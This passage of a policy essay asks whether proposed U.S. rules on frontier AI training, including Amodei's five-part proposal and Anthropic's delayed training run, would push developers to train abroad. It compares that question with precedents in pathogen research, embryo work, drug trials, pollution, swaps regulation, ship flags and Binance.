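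The proposal of 30 November was more specific. In an essay published that day, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

- Developers would assess the risks of models they train or use internally, as well as those they release.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would carry out mandatory tests.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
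- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or deployment of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety and security.

In the earlier comparison between Texas and a foreign site, only a power to halt training runs could justify building a new data centre abroad, and only if officials used it often. A company planning to escape that power would be unlikely to ask for it. As with the FRONTIER Act, though, wording that covered only training inside the United States would still let companies avoid the rule by training abroad.

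Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human intentions. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work and that more than 100 others would follow.

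*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a model that advances the frontier for research on later models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require.

Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier comparison, a year's delay cost the San Francisco company $2 billion. At that rate, six weeks would cost it about $230 million, nearly three times as much as testing one run before release. If Anthropic's costs are similar, it has accepted a larger burden at home than most of the rules a developer might move abroad to avoid would impose.

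However, outsiders can't confirm that the run was otherwise ready to begin in November, and a company can end its own delay at any time. Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, though one day's trading is a poor measure of what the delay will cost.

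### Critics and the reply

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, sees Amodei's campaign as an attempt to use regulation against competitors. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he claimed after the November essay that Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the law to apply from 10^25 operations. The article puts today's leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. Sacks argued that the lower threshold would cover many smaller companies, and presumably also a start-up that only adapted a free model of that size. The article adds that the essay appeared shortly after Google released Gemini 4, a strong new model.

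The criticism of the threshold, which matches the EU's but is a tenth of the states', is fair. Congress could address it by exempting companies with low revenue. Without that exemption, a low threshold would also bind start-ups that, unlike Anthropic, own no large American data centres and could rent chips abroad.

Sacks had offered a second explanation in September. He wrote that developers' wish to slow down was not purely altruistic, because they faced huge product-liability claims if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that they needed nobody's permission to slow down. If the aim was protection from lawsuits, this explanation fits Amodei's November proposal badly, because Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they obey the new rules. Amodei also rejects the claim that companies can act responsibly on their own, saying that nobody should trust large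 technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution.

Others doubt his role for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the leading company's terms. Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, and other critics think slowing down is not enough, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

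The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposal but worries that companies would comply only on paper. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate policy as its real one, and he doubts that anyone could write a risk-reporting duty that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. If he is right, a developer could avoid such a duty much more easily by complying on paper than by moving its chips abroad.

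### Who stayed out, and what they said about location

Garekar's list of supporters includes nobody from Meta. The most prominent opponent in the industry was Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called the risks overblown. Nvidia sells chips to developers at home and abroad, so a slowdown in training could reduce its sales wherever the data centres are. President Trump dismissed the warnings as a hoax and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

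Neither side is reported to have said that American developers would train abroad if Congress acted. This is only weak evidence that they would stay, because Trump had threatened to tax companies that build data centres overseas ten days before Amodei's second essay, which gave developers good reason not to mention such plans. Amodei discussed the location of training only for Chinese companies. He wants Washington to cut off their remote access to data centres, and argues that stricter export controls would let American developers proceed more carefully.

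## Risky research moved abroad

Biologists and drug companies have already had to decide whether to move research abroad, a choice AI developers have mostly only talked about. American rules on four kinds of research gave them some reason to work in another country, and there are fairly good records of what moved and why. Two of these rules applied only to federally funded research, rather than being site-based, developer-based or market-based, so a scientist could avoid them at home by finding another funder.

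### Pathogens and the funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example by helping it spread between mammals. Its supporters hope to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, and its critics fear that an altered strain will escape. On October 17, 2014, after several accidents at U.S. laboratories, the U.S. government (2014) stopped releasing new federal money for experiments likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the respiratory tract. It asked everyone else to pause voluntarily. Officials expected to agree on a permanent policy within a year, but did not do so until December 2017.

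The funding pause applied regardless of location. A scientist who moved a federally funded experiment from North Carolina to China would still have lost new federal funding, but a private funder could have paid for the work in either place.

The argument about whether American research went abroad to avoid the pause centres on Wuhan. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, received a $3.7 million grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study bat coronaviruses, and passed part of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The Standard's *US curbs virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic* (2026) reports that the Trump administration blames gain-of-function research and a laboratory leak in China for the pandemic. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that awarded the grant, has denied that the United States funded such research there. Scientists still disagree about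 where the virus came from, but *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, records the grant's dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2014 | NIH awards the grant, and EcoHealth's first payments to a partner cover the year from June 1 |
| October 17, 2014 | The funding pause begins |
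| May 28, 2016 | NIH tells EcoHealth that the work may fall under the pause |
| July 7, 2016 | NIH decides that it does not, but sets conditions |
| December 19, 2017 | A new review process replaces the pause |
| June 2018 to May 2019 | The fifth grant year, for which EcoHealth later reports a result that NIH says it should have heard about at once |
| August 3, 2021 | EcoHealth submits its report on that year, nearly two years late |

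The grant began almost five months before the pause, so the record does not show that anyone moved this work to China to avoid it. EcoHealth had an ordinary reason to work there, since it was studying bats in the region and the Wuhan institute already had the samples and expertise. The pause covered the grant wherever the experiments took place, but NIH allowed them because it judged that the altered viruses were unlikely to become more dangerous to mammals. The auditors did not examine whether that judgment was right.

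The auditors found that NIH had supervised the work badly. Under the 2016 conditions, EcoHealth had to stop and tell NIH immediately if an altered virus grew much faster than the natural strain. For the grant's fifth year, NIH set the limit at ten times the natural strain's growth. NIH later concluded that an experiment in Wuhan had exceeded that limit. EcoHealth disputed this and said it had described the same experiment in the previous year's report. The auditors agreed with NIH that a progress report isn't immediate notification, but found that NIH had never explained what "immediate" meant. NIH does not believe that the experiments reported in either year had anything to do with the virus that caused Covid-19.

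NIH's rules required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days. It waited until July 2021, and by then it could learn little from the Wuhan institute. NIH had no direct relationship with the institute, so it depended on EcoHealth, which depended on the institute's goodwill. The institute cooperated for several years but stopped after the Covid-19 outbreak, and EcoHealth could not obtain the scientific records that NIH wanted. The government eventually barred the institute from federal funding for ten years and EcoHealth for five.

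Another audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH did not receive 81 of the 109 audit reports it required from foreign grantees. NIH gave about $257 million to 224 foreign recipients in the 2022 fiscal year.

The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an executive order issued in May, told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in China and other "countries of concern", and in any country whose oversight did not meet American standards. The order requires every recipient of a federal life-science grant to certify that it does not run, join or fund such research abroad in breach of the order. A university could therefore lose a federal grant for cancer research by spending private money on a risky virus experiment overseas. Agencies can exclude violators from life-science funding for up to five years.

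*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research both at home and abroad. For other risky work abroad, the head of the funding agency decides whether the foreign country's oversight is good enough. Institutions that receive federal life-science money must also report privately funded gain-of-function research each year. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to comply, and the policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all US organisations from doing the research would require a statute.

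CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy was a step towards bringing other countries up to American standards, but that he would rather invest in safe facilities than prohibit the research. After twelve years, the American rule applies to grantees wherever they work, but a wholly private laboratory remains largely outside it, even in Texas, though the general laws on dangerous pathogens still apply.

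### A frozen embryo sent to Mexico

Avoiding American rules was clearly a motive in the mitochondrial case. Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in that DNA can cause fatal disease. John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, used a method called spindle transfer to treat a woman with such a fault. His team moved the chromosomes from her egg into a donor's egg that had healthy mitochondria but no chromosomes, then fertilised that egg.

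The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the resulting embryo as a drug and a biological product, so a doctor needs the agency's permission to test the method in people. Since December 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from spending money to accept applications that involve embryos with heritable genetic changes, so nobody can get permission, however good the evidence.

Very little of the work moved abroad. The team did the egg work in New York, froze the embryo there and sent it to Mexico, where Zhang's clinic implanted it. The baby was born in April 2016, according to *FDA tells NYC fertility physician to stop marketing 3-parent babies* in Becker's Hospital Review. That year Zhang told New Scientist that he had gone to Mexico because it had "no rules".

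Congress's ban cannot have sent Zhang abroad, however. BuzzFeed dates his first procedure in Mexico to the summer of 2015, months before the ban, which fits a birth the following April. The older requirement to get FDA permission was enough to make him go. The ban mattered later, when Zhang asked in April 2016 to discuss a clinical trial and the FDA declined to meet him.

Zhang may also have been wrong about Mexican law. César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano argued in 2017 that the team had broken Mexican federal regulations on research into assisted fertilisation. If they are right, Zhang benefited from weak enforcement rather than an absence of law, and comparing the two countries' statutes would not have revealed the advantage.

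American law still applied to the embryo after it left the country because the team had made it in New York. In an August letter, the FDA (2017) told Zhang that nobody could legally carry out such research in the United States and that none of the exemptions for exporting unapproved drugs covered the shipment. It also reminded him that he had promised in writing not to use the technique again in the United States to support foreign procedures until the agency allowed a trial. Despite that promise, his companies were still advertising the method, including as a treatment for age-related infertility.

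In the letter, the FDA asked Zhang how he would prevent another violation but imposed no penalty. A stem cell scientist asked in a blog post, *FDA chides US doc who genetically modified human embryo*, why the agency had not sent a formal warning letter, which is more serious. The scientist also believed that the parents had declined to let researchers follow the boy's health. If so, the experiment provided little evidence on whether the method is safe. Zhang later worked with a clinic in Kyiv to offer the technique there, and the FDA has a much weaker claim to authority over work done entirely in Ukraine.

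Britain legalised the technique under licence in 2015. A team in Newcastle reported eight births in 2025, with doctors monitoring the children's development.

### Embryonic stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can grow into almost any tissue, and scientists usually obtain them by destroying embryos a few days old. Federal law already barred the use of government money to destroy embryos. On August 9, 2001, President Bush agreed to fund research on cell lines that existed by that date, but not on lines created later. He said more than 60 lines qualified, though only about 20 proved usable. Scientists with private or state money could still create new lines in the United States.

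The best-known departure happened before the decision. In July 2001, when it was still unclear whether Washington would fund the work at all, Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, announced that he was leaving for Cambridge. Britain offered public money and a settled legal position, but it didn't have fewer rules. British scientists needed a licence for each project on embryos and had to deposit new cell lines in a national bank, while a privately funded American laboratory faced no comparable federal licensing.

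Aaron Levine reported in 2006 that American stem cell scientists received more job offers from abroad than colleagues in less controversial fields, though job offers don't show how many scientists moved. The same year, Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick counted papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that American groups had published 10 of 30 in 2002 and 20 of 77 in 2004. The American share fell from a third to about a quarter because American output doubled while other countries' output nearly tripled, which could have happened without any scientists leaving the United States.

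Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) tried to separate the policy's effect from ordinary growth abroad. They compared stem cell research with similar fields that the policy did not affect, in the United States and elsewhere, before and after 2001. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected without the policy. Most of the gap appeared between 2001 and 2003. It shrank afterwards as researchers at elite American universities and those with foreign partners caught up.

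The policy therefore slowed American work and pushed some of it into collaborations, but these studies don't document a large move abroad. Well-funded groups could get around the limit more easily by using non-federal money. Douglas Melton's laboratory at Harvard announced 17 new cell lines in 2004, made without federal money, and that November Californians voted to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research in their own state. President Obama lifted the 2001 limit in March 2009.

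### Drug trials in other countries

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective, but it can run the trials abroad. The agency accepts foreign trials if they follow good clinical practice, an international standard that includes informed consent and review by an independent ethics committee, and if FDA inspectors can check the data on site when necessary. If a company relies on foreign trials alone, it must also show that the results apply to American patients and medical practice.

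Companies have used this freedom widely. The health department's inspector general reported in 2010 that 80 percent of the drug and biological applications approved in fiscal year 2008 contained data from foreign trials, and that foreign sites had enrolled 78 percent of the participants. According to the FDA, about 35 percent of participants in trials of novel drugs approved from 2015 to 2019 were in the United States. Most participants were abroad in both counts, but the counts differ in scope, so they don't show whether the foreign share fell.

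According to the 2010 report, the FDA inspected only 0.7 percent of foreign trial sites, compared with 1.9 percent of domestic ones, so it was already accepting nearly all domestic data without an inspection. Companies could also run early trials abroad without telling the FDA, which would learn of them only if they later applied to test or sell the drug in the United States.

Avoiding rules was a minor motive for most of these trials. Seth Glickman and colleagues found in 2009 that the 20 largest American drug companies were running 157 of their 509 late-stage trials entirely outside the United States. They attributed the trend mainly to lower costs and faster recruitment of patients, though they also mentioned the growing burden of bureaucracy in rich countries. Regulation matters more to small companies that run a drug's first human trial in Australia. A hospital's ethics committee can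 approve most trials there, and the company only has to notify the national regulator, whereas the FDA reviews an application before the first dose. Australia also refunds part of the cost, so it is hard to tell how many companies go there only for the lighter procedure.

The FDA's power to refuse approval brought companies back. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent sought approval for a lung cancer drug, sintilimab, based on a trial conducted only in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do more trials first, and the next month the agency declined to approve the drug. The FDA didn't need authority over Chinese hospitals, because the companies wanted to sell the drug in the United States.

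The US government has recently moved to restrict investors as well. Holland & Knight's *Outbound And Down* (2026) describes a Treasury proposal from October 2026 that would add biotechnology to the controls on American investment in countries such as China. The proposal could affect investments in clinical research there, though not agreements to license a Chinese company's drug. Its aim is national security, so it would not protect people who take part in Chinese trials.

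### How a gigawatt training site compares

| Research | Trigger of the US rule | What went abroad | Was avoiding the rule a motive? | Did the US rule follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Federal funding | Nothing known; the Wuhan grant came before the pause | Not on the record | Yes on paper, with poor supervision |
| Mitochondrial replacement | Making, testing or exporting the embryo | One frozen embryo and its implantation | Yes | Yes, because the team made the embryo in New York, but without a penalty |
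| Embryonic stem cells | Federal funding | A few scientists and some collaborative work | Partly; public money and legal certainty mattered more | Yes for federal money, which researchers could replace |
| Drug trials | Sale in the United States | Most trial participants | Seldom the main one | Yes, when a company applied for approval |

The clearest case of avoidance, Zhang's clinic, was also the smallest and needed only a freezer, a courier and a room in Mexico. Drug companies could use existing hospitals. But the San Francisco company would have to build a gigawatt data centre, which is too large a project to start on impulse to avoid a regulator.

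Renting chips removes much of that difference, as it did for the Chinese developers in Malaysia. For a developer, a data centre with spare chips is similar to a foreign hospital with patients ready to enrol, and the finished model can be moved as easily as Zhang's embryo was. Refining a model or training a small one abroad is therefore closer to these precedents than a frontier pretraining run is.

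Controlling market access would bring less offshore work under domestic rules in AI than in medicine. A company can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it, so even a company that tests in secret must eventually show its data. American law requires no such approval for an AI model, and a developer can profit from a model that it only uses internally. The EU's AI Act is closer to the FDA's approach.

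The funding rules are also poorly suited to AI, because frontier developers pay for training with their own revenue and investors' money. The certification in the 2025 order would be easier to copy. The government could require any developer that sells it AI services to certify that its foreign training runs meet the same safety standards as its domestic ones, much as a university is now accountable for research it funds overseas. A developer that valued its federal contracts would have a reason to comply, though the requirement would end if it gave up those contracts.

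Zhang's case suggests that the home state keeps a strong claim to jurisdiction when only part of the work moves abroad. Zhang's team made its embryo in New York. Similarly, the San Francisco company's engineers would probably run a training job in Abu Dhabi from California.

Wuhan is the most useful precedent for a company that goes abroad only for electricity, because the failure of oversight there did not depend on anyone trying to avoid a rule. NIH relied on its grantee, EcoHealth, which relied on a foreign laboratory, and the laboratory stopped answering when its records mattered most. American officials investigating an accident in Abu Dhabi could have the same problem if an Emirati operator held the evidence. The developer is better placed than EcoHealth was, because it can copy the training logs and test results to California during the run, and a regulator could set that requirement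 before the run starts.

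## Production, finance and shipping moved to lighter rules

Rules on pollution, finance and safety at sea have all given companies a reason to consider moving abroad, as medical rules did for Zhang's clinic. How readily they went depended largely on how much they had to move. A steelmaker that leaves needs another steelworks, while a bank can sign its next contract through a different subsidiary.

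### Environmental rules and factories

By the early 1990s, complying with federal environmental rules cost the United States about 2.1 percent of its GDP a year. The country also had a chronic trade deficit, and many people suspected that the rules were driving factories to pollution havens, countries that attract polluting industries because their environmental rules are lax. *Environmental Regulation and the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Jaffe, Peterson and colleagues, 1995) reviewed the research and found little support for this suspicion. Most estimated effects were small, statistically insignificant or dependent on how the researchers did the analysis.

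Many of the early studies were cross-sections, which compare industries or places at one time. Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger, for example, found that the United States did not import more from Mexico in industries with high pollution-control costs at home. An industry's labour needs explained the pattern of imports much better. Other economists compared American states and found that strict rules had little effect on where companies opened new plants. Jaffe and colleagues add that new environmental rules seldom make a company move an existing plant, because moving costs too much. But a government survey they cite suggested that some furniture makers had moved their factories from California to Mexico after the state tightened its limits on fumes from paints and solvents.

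Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, explained why data from a single point in time could miss a real effect of regulation on trade. Mexico has plenty of labour and exports goods that are cheap to make cleanly, while Canada has natural resources and exports paper pulp and metals, which are dirty to make. The United States therefore bought clean goods from a poor neighbour with presumably lax rules and dirty goods from a rich one with strict rules. Trade data from one year would not show dirty production moving to lax countries, even if stricter American rules had increased imports from both.

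Levinson and Taylor instead compared each of about 130 industries with itself between 1977 and 1986, when pollution-control costs rose sharply. They estimated this equation:

net imports = a × pollution-control costs + b × tariffs + a constant for each industry + a constant for each year + error

Net imports are imports minus exports, as a share of the industry's American output. The industry constant accounts for lasting advantages such as Canada's forests, and the year constant accounts for changes that affect every industry, such as a recession. *a* therefore measures the link between an industry's rising costs and its rising net imports.

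Levinson and Taylor corrected a second bias. If the dirtiest factories in an industry close first, the average cost of those that remain falls, so an industry badly hurt by the rules can look lightly burdened. They avoided this by predicting each industry's costs from changes, such as rising incomes, in the states where it was concentrated.

| | Mexico | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in net imports when control costs rise 1 percent | 0.2 percent | 0.4 percent |
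| The same, after the second correction | 0.4 percent | 0.6 percent |
| Extra net imports a year for the average industry | $14 million | $79 million |
| Growth in the average industry's total trade, 1977 to 1986 | $154 million | $601 million |

So the effect was about a tenth of the growth in trade. Net imports also rise when a Mexican company expands on its own, so these figures don't measure how many American factories moved.

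### Why the heaviest plants moved least

*Footloose and Pollution-Free* (Ederington, Levinson and Minier, 2005) found that steel, paper and chemical plants responded to the cost of pollution control no more strongly than other industries, and probably less. These plants pay the most for pollution control, so they should have the strongest reason to leave, but they are hard to move. The paper covered 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992 and measured three obstacles to moving: shipping costs, the fixed cost of the plant, and the benefit of being near similar firms.

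The cost of the plant mattered most. A cement works or pulp mill is a large investment that its owner can't move, and differences in regulation may disappear before a new plant recovers its cost. A 1 percent rise in environmental costs was associated with a 0.04 percent rise in net imports among the least mobile industries and a 0.32 percent rise among the most mobile.

How much production moves also depends on the form of the rule. In the theoretical model in Markusen's *Costly Pollution Abatement, Competitiveness, and Plant Location Decisions* (1996), rules that raise a plant's fixed costs, such as a requirement for better burners, shift much less production than rules that raise the cost of each unit, such as a requirement for cleaner fuel.

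However, heavy industry can also move production without moving a plant. A steel company with works in two countries can raise output at one and cut it at the other. Climate policy researchers call the resulting rise in emissions abroad carbon leakage. An OECD paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025), estimates that in the median case this rise offsets about 3 percent of the cut at home, but the average is 14 percent because a few industries, such as basic metals, leak much more. Another OECD paper, *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade*, estimates an offset of around 13 percent for cement and steel plants in 140 countries.

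It is less clear whether stricter environmental rules push new investment elsewhere. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (2026), a systematic review of schemes that make companies buy permits for their emissions, found evidence that investment had moved away from the European scheme and China's pilot schemes, but mixed evidence on trade in goods. Chiappini and Gerard (2025), in *Environmental regulation and foreign direct investments*, found a pollution haven effect in investment across 111 countries. But Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix (2026), in *Environmental regulation and FDI*, found none overall in nearly 80,000 foreign manufacturing projects between 2003 and 2018. Chiappini and Gerard measured the strictness of rules with an index that separates having a rule from enforcing it, whereas Carril-Caccia and colleagues used a survey of business executives.

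The second study, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, found that when a country tightened its environmental rules, its companies bought more existing foreign businesses but did not build more new plants abroad. In polluting industries, however, companies from rich countries responded by doing more of both in poorer countries. Buying a plant is quicker than building one, and it may also avoid the newest standards, which many countries apply only to new plants.

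Governments have started to use border charges to offset differences in regulation. Since January 2026 the EU has charged importers of steel, cement, aluminium and several other goods for the emissions from making them. A steelmaker that leaves the EU to avoid its carbon price still pays a similar price on the steel it sells there.

### Swaps without a parent's guarantee

Banks avoided part of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010, without needing new buildings. The act covered swaps, contracts in which two parties exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Such contracts had spread losses in the 2008 crisis. The US government committed up to $182 billion to rescue the insurer AIG, which had sold large amounts of protection against loan defaults, much of it through a London office. Dodd-Frank required dealers to report their swaps, to pass standard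 ones through a clearing house that guarantees payment, and to trade many of them on regulated platforms.

Congress limited the act's reach abroad to activities with a "direct and significant" connection to American commerce and to attempts at evasion. In July 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, explained how it would apply this limit. Many of the rules would cover trades between an American bank's London subsidiary and other foreign dealers if the bank guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, but generally not otherwise.

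The banks then removed the parent guarantees from their contracts. A New York bank could still trade with a French one through the same London subsidiary. The only change was that the French bank could no longer claim against the parent if the subsidiary failed. In August 2015 Reuters reported that some American swaps markets had lost 95 percent of their trading volume in less than two years. That figure reflects where banks booked their trades, and some of the traders and much of the risk did not move.

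The banks had mainly changed their legal form, so the lack of a guarantee may have protected the parent less than it appeared to. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from investment funds onto its own books, although it had no legal duty to rescue the funds. Customers might expect a bank to do the same for a London subsidiary that carries its name.

In May 2016 the CFTC closed part of the gap with a rule on collateral for swaps outside clearing houses. The rule covered any foreign subsidiary in the American parent's consolidated accounts, whether or not the parent guaranteed its swaps. A bank would find it far harder to remove a subsidiary from its accounts than to delete a guarantee from a contract. But the rule let many subsidiaries comply with comparable foreign rules instead.

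European law closed much of the remaining gap. The large economies had agreed in 2009 to reform their swaps markets together, but Europe moved more slowly, which made it advantageous to trade in London. European clearing requirements began in June 2016 and trading on regulated platforms became compulsory in January 2018, so the gap lasted about three years for clearing and almost four for platform trading. The CFTC never fully closed it from the American side. A rule it adopted in 2020 left out foreign subsidiaries of banking groups that the Federal Reserve supervises, including the largest American banks.

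### Flags of convenience

A ship has the nationality of the country that registers it, and that country is responsible for its safety and working conditions at sea. Some countries accept owners from anywhere, charge low taxes and allow foreign crews. Critics call their registrations "flags of convenience". In 1922 the American owner of two ocean liners moved them to the Panamanian register so that they could serve alcohol during Prohibition. Liberia opened a similar register in 1948. By the early 2020s Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together had more than 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage on their registers.

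A ship registered under a new flag still carries the same cargo between the same ports, usually under the same management. International law calls for a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but in 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that other states could not refuse to recognise a registration because the link was missing.

Using foreign subsidiaries and flags could change which laws applied to a ship. In *McCulloch v. Sociedad Nacional* (1963), the US Supreme Court considered ships that carried an American company's bananas to American ports. A foreign subsidiary owned the ships, which had Honduran flags and crews. Despite the ships' regular visits to the United States, the Court held that American labour law did not govern the crews' union election, because Congress had not clearly said that it should.

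Shipping safety rules became stricter after the *Amoco Cadiz*, a Liberian-registered tanker that belonged to an American oil group, ran aground off Brittany in March 1978 and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of crude oil. French claimants sued in Chicago, where the group was based, and the court held the American parent liable in 1984. The claimants did not receive a final award, of about $200 million, until 1992.

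In 1982, 14 European maritime authorities began jointly inspecting foreign ships in their ports, a system known as port state control, because their governments didn't want to depend on lawsuits. Each authority promised to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called. Inspectors check a ship against international conventions on safety and pollution, and they can detain it until the owner repairs it. They apply those standards even to ships whose flag state never accepted the conventions, so registering in such a state doesn't exempt a ship.

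The authorities also share their results in a common database, so an owner whose ship fails in Rotterdam can't conceal that by taking it to Le Havre. They publish lists of flags with good and bad records and inspect ships under the bad ones more often, which gave registers a reason to improve. Since 2011 they have aimed to inspect every ship that calls, and the riskiest every few months. Similar arrangements now cover most of the world's seas.

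The safety gap therefore lasted about 60 years from the first Panamanian registrations. The gap in working conditions lasted until 2013, when an international labour convention took effect whose rules port inspectors can also check. The tax advantage remains, and ships can still escape the rules by avoiding strict ports. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers, many with obscure insurers and frequently changing flags, have carried Russian oil past European coasts to buyers elsewhere. European inspectors have little power over ships that only pass by.

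### Binance and its American customers

Binance, which became the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, started in Shanghai in 2017. It left when China banned such exchanges that year, and Japan's regulator warned it in 2018 for operating there without a licence. It then presented Malta as its base, until the Maltese regulator said in 2020 that it had never authorised the company. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, began saying that Binance had no headquarters.

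Binance moved staff and offices between countries but kept its American customers. American law requires a company that handles their money, wherever it is based, to register and to have controls against money laundering. In 2019 Binance announced that it would block Americans and helped set up a separate exchange for them. Meanwhile, its employees helped valuable American customers stay, for example by suggesting that they hide their location or open accounts through foreign companies. According to the Justice Department, Binance made more than $1.6 billion in profit from American users between August 2017 and October 2022.

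In November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American laws on money laundering, unlicensed money transmission and sanctions. It agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, leave the American market completely and accept outside monitors. Zhao pleaded guilty too, stepped down, and later spent four months in prison. He had been living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle voluntarily to enter his plea. A company that large needed banks and trading partners that dealt in dollars, and the US government could have cut it off from them. The case relied heavily on the company's own internal messages.

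The gap closed after a little over six years because Binance wanted to keep doing business with people and banks that American authorities could reach. How firmly it stays closed depends partly on politics, since President Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025.

### A heavy plant with a portable product

Like a steelmaker, a company building a data centre must make a large fixed investment, in its case in the building, the power supply and the chips. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, pollution control cost the average American manufacturer about 1.2 percent of the value it added, and even a doubling of that share shifted only a modest amount of trade. Safety testing, at the 2 percent of a training run assumed earlier, is a burden of similar size. It is also a cost per model, however much the model earns, so it resembles Markusen's better burners more than the cleaner fuel. The studies of factories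 support the earlier estimate that avoiding tests alone would seldom justify building a data centre abroad.

Electricity has done more than environmental rules to move heavy industry. Japan smelted more than a million tonnes of aluminium a year in the mid-1970s. The oil shocks then made its power expensive, and within about a decade it had closed nearly all its smelters and was importing the metal. In 2007 the American company Alcoa opened a smelter in Iceland with a dedicated hydroelectric plant of 690 megawatts, roughly the power of Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio. An AI developer that builds in the Gulf for power is following the same pattern. But *Foreign Direct Investment and The Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, a study of listed firms in 23 rich countries, found that higher energy prices at home increased the firms' foreign investment only slightly.

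Trained models are harder to tax at the border than the products of heavy industry. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of aluminium and charge a tariff on it. Model weights can leave a data centre over a network or on a few hard drives, as the Chinese developers in Malaysia showed, and the developer can serve American customers without ever bringing the weights home. The EU's border charge on steel therefore has no easy equivalent for AI, and a rule on selling access to the model has to serve the same purpose.

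A developer that already has data centres in Texas and Abu Dhabi is even more like the banks, since it can choose a site for each training job much as a bank chooses which subsidiary signs a swap. The CFTC's experience suggests that lawmakers should avoid triggers that a company can change with a signature. A law could cover every subsidiary in the developer's consolidated accounts, as the 2016 collateral rule did, so that the San Francisco company could not escape its duties by training through an Emirati subsidiary. It could also apply whenever the parent receives or uses the weights, because a training run abroad is of little use to the parent until then.

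Port inspections are a good example for regulating the sale of AI systems, and cooperation between governments would make such inspections stronger. If testing agencies shared their results as port authorities do, a developer could not take a model that failed in one market and sell it in another where regulators didn't know about the failure. But an inspector can see a ship's rusty hull in port, while a finished model contains little evidence of what happened at the training site. A model used only within the company would avoid these inspections entirely, as tankers do when they pass Europe's coast without entering its ports.

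AI development also leaves less time to correct mistakes. Regulators took three to four years to deal with the swaps and six with Binance, and safety inspections at sea took six decades. If the power of the largest AI site kept doubling every ten months, it would grow about twelvefold over a three-year gap. A regulator could then impose duties on the next training run, but it could not retrieve every copy of the weights trained in the meantime.
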